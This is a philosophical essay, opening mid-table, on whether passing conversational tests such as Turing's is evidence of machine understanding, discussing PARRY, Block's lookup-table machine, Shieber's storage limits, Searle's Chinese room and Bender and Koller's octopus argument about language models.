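| Five questions | 77% | 3% | 25 | 20% |
| Ten questions | 60% | 0.1% | 613 | 86% |
| Ten questions, evasions excused | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 1.7% |

Passing a ten-question test is enough to make a sceptic fairly confident that a system understands, unless the judge makes allowances for illness, in which case a pass is almost no evidence. A failure would be comparatively weak evidence, because even a system that understands would fail the test 40 per cent of the time. The odds that the system understands would fall only to about two fifths of what they were.

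The ratio grows this quickly only if each question is an independent test. Ten questions about bookies might raise it little more than one would, because a programmer who had prepared for one of them would probably have prepared for the rest. A judge who chooses the subjects can ask about things the builders did not expect. Because of such preparation, a program built specially to pass would also lower the ratio. If it answered 80 per cent of the questions satisfactorily without understanding, ten questions would give a ratio of only 5.6, and the judge would need nearly forty to reach 613.

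RANDOM-PARRY's success therefore does not count against an unrestricted test. Its judges could not question it, and the interviews they read stayed close to subjects its lines were written for. In an unrestricted test, a judge could ask both respondents to type the word "teapot". A real patient might refuse, as Lindsay's point about uncooperative rivals suggests, but a person who wanted to help would type it. RANDOM-PARRY would almost certainly print something about racetracks or gangsters.

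Nobody has measured how often systems without understanding would pass an unrestricted test. Dennett's argument is a reason to expect that they would rarely pass, but he made it when no program came close to passing. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have since done well enough for some people to declare the test dead. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* argues that it would be a mistake to discard Turing's whole idea along with the test. The likelihood ratio supports that view, because people who decide that a test has become too easy can make it harder and still use conversation as evidence.

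### Are other people a fair comparison?

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* disputes the comparison Turing and Moor relied on. It argues that people assume a stranger can think when they see that he is human, without interviewing him first. If he then seems only to echo or evade their questions, they suspect bad faith or brain damage. On this account, people credit each other with minds mainly because they look alike, so a machine that offers only good conversation lacks the more important evidence.

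It is hard to dispute that people judge each other's understanding by conversation, and they have good reason to. Everyone knows from their own experience that a human being can mean what they say, and other people have similar brains and learnt to talk in similar ways.

But likeness mostly affects the odds before the conversation begins. A person might start out 99 per cent sure that a neighbour understands English and 1 per cent sure that a machine does. A conversation with a likelihood ratio of 613 in favour of understanding should still raise the person's confidence in the machine to 86 per cent. Likeness also can't help an examiner decide who passes an oral examination, since all the candidates are human and some fail.

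Turing also thought that people expected little of machines because they had seen a poor sample. Those machines were ugly and could each do very little, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

An intelligent visitor from another planet would be an even clearer case. Nobody would know what was inside it, so people would have to judge it by what it said and did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that if Turing's test is good for computers, it is equally good for aliens and animals. The New Atlantis allows that people might credit a non-human thing with thought if its replies made them picture a human being.

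The objection still has some force, because likeness also affects the likelihood ratio. A child who gets fifty long divisions right very probably understands division, since a child has few other ways of doing it, but nobody concludes the same about a pocket calculator that gets them right. Teachers know roughly how often pupils without understanding get good marks, but that experience doesn't apply to a machine that may have ways of answering that no pupil has. To find out how often machines pass without understanding, researchers have to run the same test on machines whose workings they know, as Colby and Hilf did with RANDOM-PARRY.

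## The objection that the right answers can come from the wrong process

Critics of the behavioural standard think a machine could hold a conversation the way a calculator does division, giving the right answers by a process that involves no understanding. Keith Gunderson, who commented on PARRY in 1981, had made a similar argument in 1964, two years before Weizenbaum published ELIZA.

### Rocks and toes

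In a 1964 article in *Mind*, Gunderson parodied Turing by asking whether rocks can imitate, then replacing the question with a toe-stepping game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole at the bottom of a wall, and one of two hidden players, a man and a woman, steps on it. The interrogator has to tell by feel which player is the man. Then a box of rocks takes the man's place. When an electric eye detects the foot, the box drops a rock on the toe. If the interrogator is wrong as often as before, then by Turing's reasoning rocks can imitate.

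The box achieves one result that a person can, but it has no foot and no wish to deceive anybody. Gunderson also used the American legend of John Henry, a railway worker who competed against a steam drill. The drill outlasted him, which proved that digging tunnels does not require muscles, not that the drill had them.

However, stepping on a toe is a single act, while an interrogator in Turing's game can ask about anything. Gunderson also complained that thinking covers many abilities and that the game tests only one. *The Turing test as interactive proof* lists him among those who think a machine could pass and still lack something, in his case flexible behaviour. Turing's defenders can reply that an inflexible machine would fail when asked about sonnets, chess and Mr Pickwick. Gunderson's parody fits PARRY's tests better, since the judges saw only short interviews about one man's troubles.

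In his 1981 commentary, Gunderson argued that matching a patient's inputs and outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching his internal processes. A second patient with the same suspicions but better manners would answer the same questions differently, so matching answers aren't necessary. They aren't sufficient either, because a program can print the words of a humiliated man without containing anything that corresponds to humiliation, as the 1971 version of PARRY did.

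Colby had already conceded the point about sufficiency. But a defender of the behavioural standard can also accept it and argue that many different mechanisms can achieve understanding, just as many can dig a tunnel. To answer that, a critic needs an example of a system that converses faultlessly, but that hardly anyone would say understands once they learn how it works. The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in 1981.

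### The standard Block attacked

Block began by strengthening the behavioural standard he meant to attack. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. Defining intelligence as passing the test treats the test as infallible, so he replaced passing with a disposition to pass. This still relied on human judges, who might be prejudiced against a machine's style or too easily fooled. His example of gullibility was ELIZA, and he never mentioned PARRY. He therefore removed the judge and required "sensible" replies instead, assuming for the sake of argument that "sensible" could be defined without circularity.

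The last change to the standard accounted for intelligent people who don't show it because they are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. They have the capacity to answer well even if they are not disposed to. Under the final version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

This version withstands the usual objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just tendencies to behave in certain ways. A good enough actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how an actor with no intelligence could perfectly imitate an intelligent person, since doing so seems to require intelligence.

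### The lookup-table machine

Block's machine is such an actor. Consider every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of these series is finite, though very large. A team of programmers keeps only those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions. The machine then needs very little machinery:

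1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

It carries on like this for an hour. In a version that stores less, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point.

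The machine meets the repaired standard because it has a sensible reply ready for anything the judge types. Yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it compares what the judge has typed with a list and prints the next line. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as *The Turing test as interactive proof* notes, but Block was the first to work out the argument in detail.

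Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. Two systems could therefore say the same things in every possible conversation even though only one of them was intelligent. A machine could still be intelligent without working like a human being. Block would count friendly, talkative Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be quite different from ours. He rules out one kind of process but doesn't specify which kinds are good enough.

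One might object that Block has simply changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replied with a story about a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers this stops admiring his chess, even though the moves are the same. So people already allow that a performance may come only from someone else's intelligence.

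### Counting the entries

The number of entries in the tree depends on how many different remarks the judge can make at each turn. If there are N possible remarks and the judge takes n turns, the last layer alone contains

N × N × … × N = Nⁿ entries

Even a very easy test shows how quickly the number of entries grows. Suppose the judge types exactly five words at a time, using only the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary that Block suggested as a way to shrink the machine. That gives 850⁵, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁴, possible strings. If only one in a thousand makes sense and the judge promises to type only those, the machine still needs replies to 4.4 × 10¹¹ opening remarks. By the seventh turn it needs about 3 × 10⁸¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at 10⁸⁰.

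Block considered a longer test. He started from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumed that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful, so a conversation of 100 such sentences can go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. The tree stores only one reply to each of the judge's 50 remarks, which makes it much smaller, but it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

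McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge a more realistic range of input of up to 85 words a turn from a vocabulary of 10,000, plus a few invented words and some punctuation.

| Test | Possible remarks per turn | Judge's turns | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words of Basic English | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 | 3 × 10⁸¹ |
| Block's sentences, as a tree | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
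| McDermott's rules | 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ | 50 | about 10¹⁸³⁷⁶ |

McDermott gives the last total as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but his own figures multiply to the number in the table. Under his rules, the possible opening remarks alone outnumber the smallest volumes of space that physicists recognise in the observable universe, of which there are about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the standard he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for all possible machines, not just real ones. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys, because one can coherently describe a creature that has only a heart. In the same way, Block argued, one can coherently describe a lookup-table machine that converses as well as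 a person but has no intelligence, so the ability to converse is not the same thing as intelligence.

This objection defeats the views that passing the test defines understanding or logically guarantees it, but it has much less force against the view that passing is evidence of understanding. A vet who hears a heartbeat can safely infer that the animal has kidneys, even if philosophers can imagine a creature with a heart and no kidneys. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, make a similar reply to Block. They argue that Turing meant only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks, and that he didn't need to claim more.

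Block thought the machine might be physically as well as logically possible, because if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, its tapes could fit inside a human head. He also pointed out that people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as most people might need just a fairly small number of trees, combined with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's.

McDermott objects that nobody has proposed a realistic way to shrink the table that much without serious AI research. If the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later, a pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that stores the name and prints it when asked needs only one set. But such a program keeps information about the conversation, and with enough devices of this sort it no longer works like Block's table. Block's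 hybrid is therefore an open possibility, and the absurdity of the pure table doesn't show how intelligent the hybrid would be.

A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is no counterexample, because it doesn't behave as an intelligent person would. One possible difference is that a table finished last year would contain no news from this week. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. The castaway could still hear the news from the judge and discuss it sensibly, but it is at least logically possible for the machine to do the same, if its programmers had written replies to every piece of news a judge might report.

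### Shieber's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's objection as a matter of logic. But he argues in *The Turing test as interactive proof* that passing the test can be extremely strong evidence that a machine is not a lookup table, because no real table could be big enough to pass.

His first step goes from the questions a judge asks to the questions the judge might have asked. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a board and 75 land on red, then more than half of the board is probably red. Likewise, suppose a judge picks k test conversations at random from all the possible ones and the machine replies sensibly in three quarters of them. Shieber shows that if the machine could handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance of its doing so well is below

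e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 about 1 in 10²⁷.

In the second step, he asks how much storage a table would need in order to handle so large a share of the possible conversations. English text carries about five bits of information per word, because much of it is predictable. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations, so a table that stores S bits can cover only about log₂ S bits of conversation. Shieber put the storage capacity of the entire accessible universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous figure:

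log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits ≈ 130 words

At normal speaking speed, that is less than a minute. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the conversation lasts only about four minutes. Shieber argues that infinitely divisible matter would not help either, because current physics limits the information in a region however finely matter divides.

A table the size of the universe also couldn't reply in time, since a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, added this constraint, which reduces the longest test a table could pass to about 27 seconds, even with storage at the finest scale physics allows. A sphere one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could pass a test of about 5.6 seconds. On the same assumptions, a ten-terabyte disk could cover about nine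 words. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber (2015) described a test of a few seconds as "no Turing Test at all".

Block anticipated part of this reply. If defenders require that the machine not rely on an exponentially growing store, they are setting a condition on its inner workings and so accepting the psychologism he argued for. He also thought the condition might exclude too much, since human brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable in a long enough conversation. Pruss (2024) proposes a blunter condition of the same kind, limiting a contestant's memory to within a factor of about ten of a person's.

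Block is right that any such condition concerns what happens inside the machine. But Shieber's calculation shows that a judge can check the condition from the machine's behaviour, without opening it, because it is physically impossible to pass a long, unrestricted test without meeting the condition.

Shieber's argument rules out only memorised conversations. As he acknowledges, it leaves open every other way of answering without understanding. He gives the example of a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's remarks to the other. The program needs almost no memory and can convince both judges for hours. It fails without outside help, so a fair test has to isolate the contestant.

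Transcripts are even weaker evidence. Someone who knows which subjects a program can handle can keep to them and produce a flawless conversation, and a later reader can't tell that the subjects were chosen this way. PARRY's diagnostic interviews all covered the same narrow range of subjects.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block wrote that all the intelligence his lookup-table machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He considered the objection that the same could be said of any program. He answered that people might build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and that whatever it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as a child's achievements are not her parents'. But if the lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

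Ned Block compared his imagined machine, which looks up its replies in a table, with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without any intelligence of its own. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge sat down. McDermott doubts that this difference matters. In his example, a crowd of actors records replies to every possible next remark, staying one turn ahead of the judge, who is obviously still talking to the actors. If they stay two or three turns ahead, or record everything the day before, there seems to be no point at which the judge stops talking to them. McDermott concludes that a table made in this way should be disqualified as a recording of people.

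In a footnote, Block gave a better reason for denying that the machine is intelligent. He wrote that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. His case therefore rests on how little the machine does when it answers, and his account of the programmers mainly explains why its answers sound so good.

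McDermott challenges this too. He imagines that researchers one day write an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha's thinking and understands. Programmers often speed up software by working out some of its steps in advance, and an automatic tool could do this with the model. For each possible opening remark, the tool runs the model, stores its reply and then does the same for each possible next remark. After enough rounds, the program has become an enormous list of remarks and replies, which is Block's table. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, since no step changes what it would say.

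The question is awkward, but gradual change can remove a property without any single step doing so, as when a man loses his hair. In this case one can also say that the thinking took place while the tool was running the model. Similarly, somebody had to calculate the logarithms in printed tables, but looking one up involved no calculation. McDermott regards such comparisons as a mistake, because they treat one part of the machine as a clerk and then point out that the clerk knows nothing. He is right that the clerk's ignorance proves nothing about the whole system, but during the test the whole system still does nothing except find its place in the list.

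Block was much less sure about other processes. He suggested that a computer that predicted what someone would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body would "arguably" not be intelligent either. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this suggestion went too far. The lookup table example is persuasive because its process is so simple, and the argument weakens as the process gets richer. Block admitted that he could not say much about what the necessary "richness" consists of.

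### PARRY beside the lookup table

PARRY was almost the reverse of Block's machine, which has an unimaginably large store of replies and a trivial rule for using them. PARRY had a small store, so it needed more elaborate rules. Block's machine would need a separate branch for every way an interview might have gone. PARRY reduced all those histories to a few numbers and a record of topics, so an interviewer who had insulted its looks and one who had insulted its job could get the same hostile line. Reducing the histories in this way is the same kind of device as storing Pradeep's name.

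PARRY's programmers wrote its sentences, but they had not decided which line should follow a particular twenty-minute conversation. The program's rules determined that. Its memory would also fall far below any limit that Pruss or Shieber might set. So neither Block's example nor Shieber's answer to it settles whether PARRY understood.

PARRY fails the repaired behavioural standard, which requires a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, because it could not reply sensibly outside its few prepared subjects. Block and his opponents could agree that PARRY did not understand, since it lacked both the required behaviour and any obviously rich internal process. They would disagree about a program that could answer well on any subject an interrogator chose and was small enough to fit in a real computer. Shieber's calculation shows that such a program could not be reading its answers from a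 list of conversations, but it does not show whether the program understood what was said.

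## The objection that following rules is not grasping meaning

Block left open whether a program that could discuss any subject, and still fit in a real computer, would be intelligent, because he thought that depended on how the program worked. The American philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however it works, can make a computer understand anything just by running on it.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used as his example programs written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. Given a short story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. It relied on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

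Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program therefore explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, for instance to state a hypothesis precisely and test it.

### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching symbols between batches and passing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, which is what he means by calling the rules "formal". He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and call the symbols he passes back "answers".

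Searle imagines that the rules eventually become so good, and he so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but he doesn't know that the Chinese symbols tell a story. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules doesn't understand the story either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

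Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German. But he thinks some cases are clear, and that the computer's understanding of the story is zero, like an adding machine's.

In 1984 Searle put the general argument into numbered steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in this form:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
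2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of, nor sufficient for, semantic content.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The room example is meant to support step 3.

Some critics object to step 1 because a running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument this way: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Searle's partial answer was that the same program can be run by silicon, water pipes or a man with a rulebook, so if a computer understood because of some special property of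 silicon, the program alone would not explain its understanding. The parody still shows that we can't work out what a running program can do just from the fact that programs are formal.

### Why this is not Block's objection

Block's lookup-table machine fails because it does so little when it answers. A program that went through the same steps as a human mind would satisfy Block but not Searle. Searle wrote that the possibility of getting the same answers from different principles was "not the point at all", because a person with a rulebook could follow whatever principles the programmers chose and still understand nothing.

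Searle also didn't think that understanding was limited to human beings or living things. He called the brain a machine, and left it open that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, or that engineers might one day build something with the brain's powers. But he denied that running a program could be enough for understanding.

### Could something other than the man understand?

The most common answer is the systems reply. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Block was one of the first to press this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He could therefore deny that his own machine was intelligent without concluding that no program is.

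Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and could even work outdoors, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. If critics say that a "subsystem" in the man understands Chinese, Searle replies that it knows only that one squiggle follows another.

However, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in him understands it. The philosopher David Cole considered what would happen if people outside the room asked personal questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not describe Searle. If the rules also covered Korean, the room might answer in Korean, describing quite different memories and denying that it knew any Chinese. Cole concluded that any mind the program created would be distinct from the man who ran it, so the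 man could not tell us what that mind understood.

Memorising the rules is also much harder to imagine than it sounds. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or piece of a word. A man who did one every second without sleeping would take more than 6,000 years. Dennett thought that speed was essential to intelligence, so such a slow system wouldn't count. Tim Maudlin disagreed, with good reason, since people would still understand things even if some creature thought a thousand times faster than they do. But even if speed doesn't matter, few people have reliable intuitions about a man who has memorised 100 billion numbers.

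Neither side has won this exchange. Searle's example doesn't rule out that the system understands, but his opponents' only reason for thinking it does is how well it converses. Searle accused them of assuming what they had to prove, since the dispute was about whether conversing well is enough to show understanding.

### Adding a body or copying a brain

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer that only exchanges symbols can't know what a hamburger is, but they propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can learn words as a child does. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would process them without knowing where they came from, and send out others without knowing that they moved the robot's arm.

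The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a man shuffling papers is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world. Other links might work, but nobody has established which ones would, so this exchange also remains open. Still, the robot reply doesn't support the claim that typed conversation guarantees understanding, because its supporters agree that a system also needs some connection to what the words are about. They could still treat good conversation as evidence of that connection.

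In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding.

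Searle's critics ask what would happen if surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that responded exactly as the neurons had. The patient would keep talking as before. On Searle's view, he might at some point stop meaning anything by it, though nobody could tell when. This is awkward for Searle, especially because he never identified the power that the chips would lack. He called that an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

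Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated adding machine produces real sums, so the comparison supports his objection only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, which the two sides dispute.

### Other minds again

The other-minds reply repeats Turing's point that people know about one another's thoughts only from behaviour. Searle dismissed it in a few sentences. He wrote that his question was what he was attributing to other people when he said that they understood, not how he knew that they did. He argued that the room showed the right behaviour could occur without understanding.

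Searle came closer to Turing elsewhere in the article. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as one knew nothing more about it. So he accepted behaviour as evidence, but thought it would lose its force once people learnt that a formal program explained the behaviour.

Finding a hidden typist would count against the machine's understanding, because the typist's understanding would explain the good replies. But if running the right program is one way to understand, finding a program is no more reason for doubt than finding neurons in a person's head. Finding a program therefore counts against understanding only if the Chinese room argument has already shown that running a program is not enough for understanding. The argument remains an objection to the claim that passing the test logically guarantees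 understanding. Its force against the weaker claim, that passing is evidence of understanding, depends on how convincing one finds it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that if a system used language as well as people do in every situation and still didn't "really" understand, no test could detect what was missing, and its absence wouldn't affect anything people use language for. Searle's later writings connect what is missing with consciousness, but the encyclopedia notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support that connection.

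### PARRY in the room

A patient clerk could carry out the 1971 version of PARRY by hand, though nobody could hold a fluent conversation in Chinese by following a rulebook. He would need lists of patterns, a box of prepared replies and a sheet of paper with three columns for fear, anger and mistrust. Suppose the patterns and replies were in Chinese and the columns had only numbers at the top. The clerk would match some shapes, raise the figure in column two, copy out a reply and subtract one from the column after each exchange. He would do all this without knowing that anybody had insulted him or feeling angry.

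Searle wrote that his argument applied to ELIZA as much as to Schank's programs, and it plainly covers PARRY too. But critics hardly need it to deny that PARRY understood. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands because it answers like a Chinese speaker, whereas PARRY as a whole answered a question about paying the rent by giving the time.

Colby's 1981 article appeared in the journal that had published Searle's the year before, and several commentators compared the two. Abelson, who with Schank had written the book on story understanding that Searle criticised, saw PARRY as a challenge to Searle. It is hard to see how PARRY's success could challenge him, since he assumes from the start that a program might converse perfectly, and one that converses fairly well gives him nothing new to explain. PARRY's simulated emotions do not strengthen the challenge, because the clerk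 can keep track of them on his sheet of paper.

Lindsay considered Searle's point moot because nobody claimed that PARRY had intentions. This matches Colby's usual position, although his group called the goals in the 1974 program "intentions", and he once said PARRY's recogniser could "grasp the meaning" of a message. Searle's point still applies to anyone who uses PARRY to argue that passing a Turing test shows understanding.

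Miller classed PARRY as weak AI, which fits best. Colby wanted a program that would make a theory of paranoia precise enough to test, which is almost exactly the use of computers that Searle had no objection to. A weak-AI model can succeed completely without understanding anything, just as a computer model of a hurricane can be accurate without producing rain.

### The octopus

Schank's group wrote its restaurant scripts by hand, but a large language model adjusts its parameters by predicting words in huge amounts of text. The dispute about such models starts largely from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper in which Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as marks on a page, has no way to learn what language means.

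They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding means working out i from e. A person who hears "Open the window!" understands it by realising that the speaker wants a particular window open. According to this argument, a learner that has encountered only expressions has no data about the intents they convey.

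To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

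The octopus handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that her correspondent means something and supplies the meaning herself. PARRY's interviewer did much the same when he took its stray remark about gangsters for a defensive answer.

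Finally a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think A would detect the octopus at this point, if A survived long enough. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar question.

The octopus argument differs from the Chinese room, though it is often treated as an updated version of it. Searle assumes perfect answers and denies that they show understanding. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will eventually answer wrongly and fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Their view is much more favorable to Turing, since it implies that a demanding enough conversation would expose a lack of understanding.

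Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from other data about the world. For Searle, photographs in a computer are only more symbols. A model that learns from pictures as well as words may therefore escape the octopus argument, but the Chinese room argument still applies to it.

### Has the prediction failed?

A current chatbot can easily give sensible advice on using sticks to fend off a bear. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller outright, because they limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and developers now commonly also train chatbots on images and on people's judgements of their answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists search, external memory and tools among the other things that shape chatbots' behaviour. But each of these additions makes the octopus argument less relevant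 to the systems people use.

One of Bender and Koller's reasons for expecting the octopus to fail was also weak. People keep finding new things to talk about, so they thought an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies. That is true of a lookup table, but a finite method can cover infinitely many cases. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses arithmetic to make a similar point about Searle's room. Anyone outside can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, so the rulebook can't just list the answers and must contain a method for adding. Searle could reply that a desk calculator has such a method too and understands nothing, but the example still shows that understanding and memorising aren't the only options.

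Bender and Koller considered a possible counterexample, programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and a surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who concludes each time a system succeeds that the task didn't require understanding is no longer predicting failure and has adopted Searle's position, in which no performance could be enough to show understanding.

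### How much meaning is in the text?

The main reply to the octopus argument disputes its definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that people understand "justice", which names no object, and "aphid-sized accordion", although none exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps a person has seen. If a country issued stamps made of glass or bigger than a house, people would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to post so that it gets delivered.

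On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its connections with other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Text contains much information about those connections because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They grant that the octopus is missing something, since it couldn't pick out a coconut. But people who don't know that water is H₂O are also missing something, and they still mean something by "water".

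This makes understanding a matter of degree. In PARRY, "bookie" led to some lines about an unpaid bet and then to the next topic, gangsters. A person connects the word with odds, horses, debt, cash and the law, and a language model has many of the same connections. By this standard, PARRY had a tiny fragment of the concept and a modern model has a large part of it. Searle would object that the man's rulebook might record all these connections and he still wouldn't understand the word, which leads back to the systems reply.

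There are also mathematical limits on what text can reveal. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) examined assertions, passages that give indirect clues to meaning, such as a line of code that checks whether two expressions are equal. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), assertions let a learner imitate the meanings of a language if its expressions are transparent enough, but the task can become uncomputable if the same expression can take different values in different contexts, meaning no procedure is guaranteed to complete it. English has many such expressions, including "I", "here" and "tomorrow". But the result concerns guaranteed success across whole classes of languages, so a learner might still do very well with English as people write it.

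*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" stops current models from attaching words to definite concepts, so they can't understand their own conversations. The worry is reasonable, because someone who knew only that A is left of B, and B is left of C, could swap "left" and "right" throughout without contradicting anything they knew. More text narrows the choice, but reading that most people write with their right hand helps only if the learner has some way to identify hands.

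*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence to the contrary. Researchers mapped the numbers that language models use to represent words onto the numbers that vision models use to represent images, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. If text placed no limits on what words mean, the two sets of numbers should not match so well. However, the researchers had both sets, while a model that has read only text has one. The finding shows that text carries much of the structure of the visible world, which weakens Nissani's claim more than Searle's.

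Another reply, made in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), is that the sentences in a model's training data already have meanings, because people who understood them wrote them for one another. Most people have only a vague idea of what counts as a bacterium, yet they use the word successfully and can rely on biologists to settle what it refers to. Perhaps a model can rely on people in the same way. But a parrot that repeats "bacteria" is also using a word that people have already given a meaning, so that alone can't be enough for understanding.

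### Meaningful words without a speaker who understands

Much recent philosophical work separates what a sentence means from whether its producer understands it. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that if a chatbot is asked for the capital of Spain and prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They call meaning "a low bar" and think their conclusion follows from a proper theory of human language, without supposing that the chatbot has intentions or any other mental states.

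This is probably right, and it means that a chatbot can produce meaningful sentences without understanding anything. A sceptic therefore can't use a chatbot's lack of understanding to show that its sentences are meaningless, and an enthusiast can't use their meaning to show that it understands. PARRY's "You want to keep me in the hospital" was a meaningful English sentence, but that was no evidence that PARRY knew what a hospital was.

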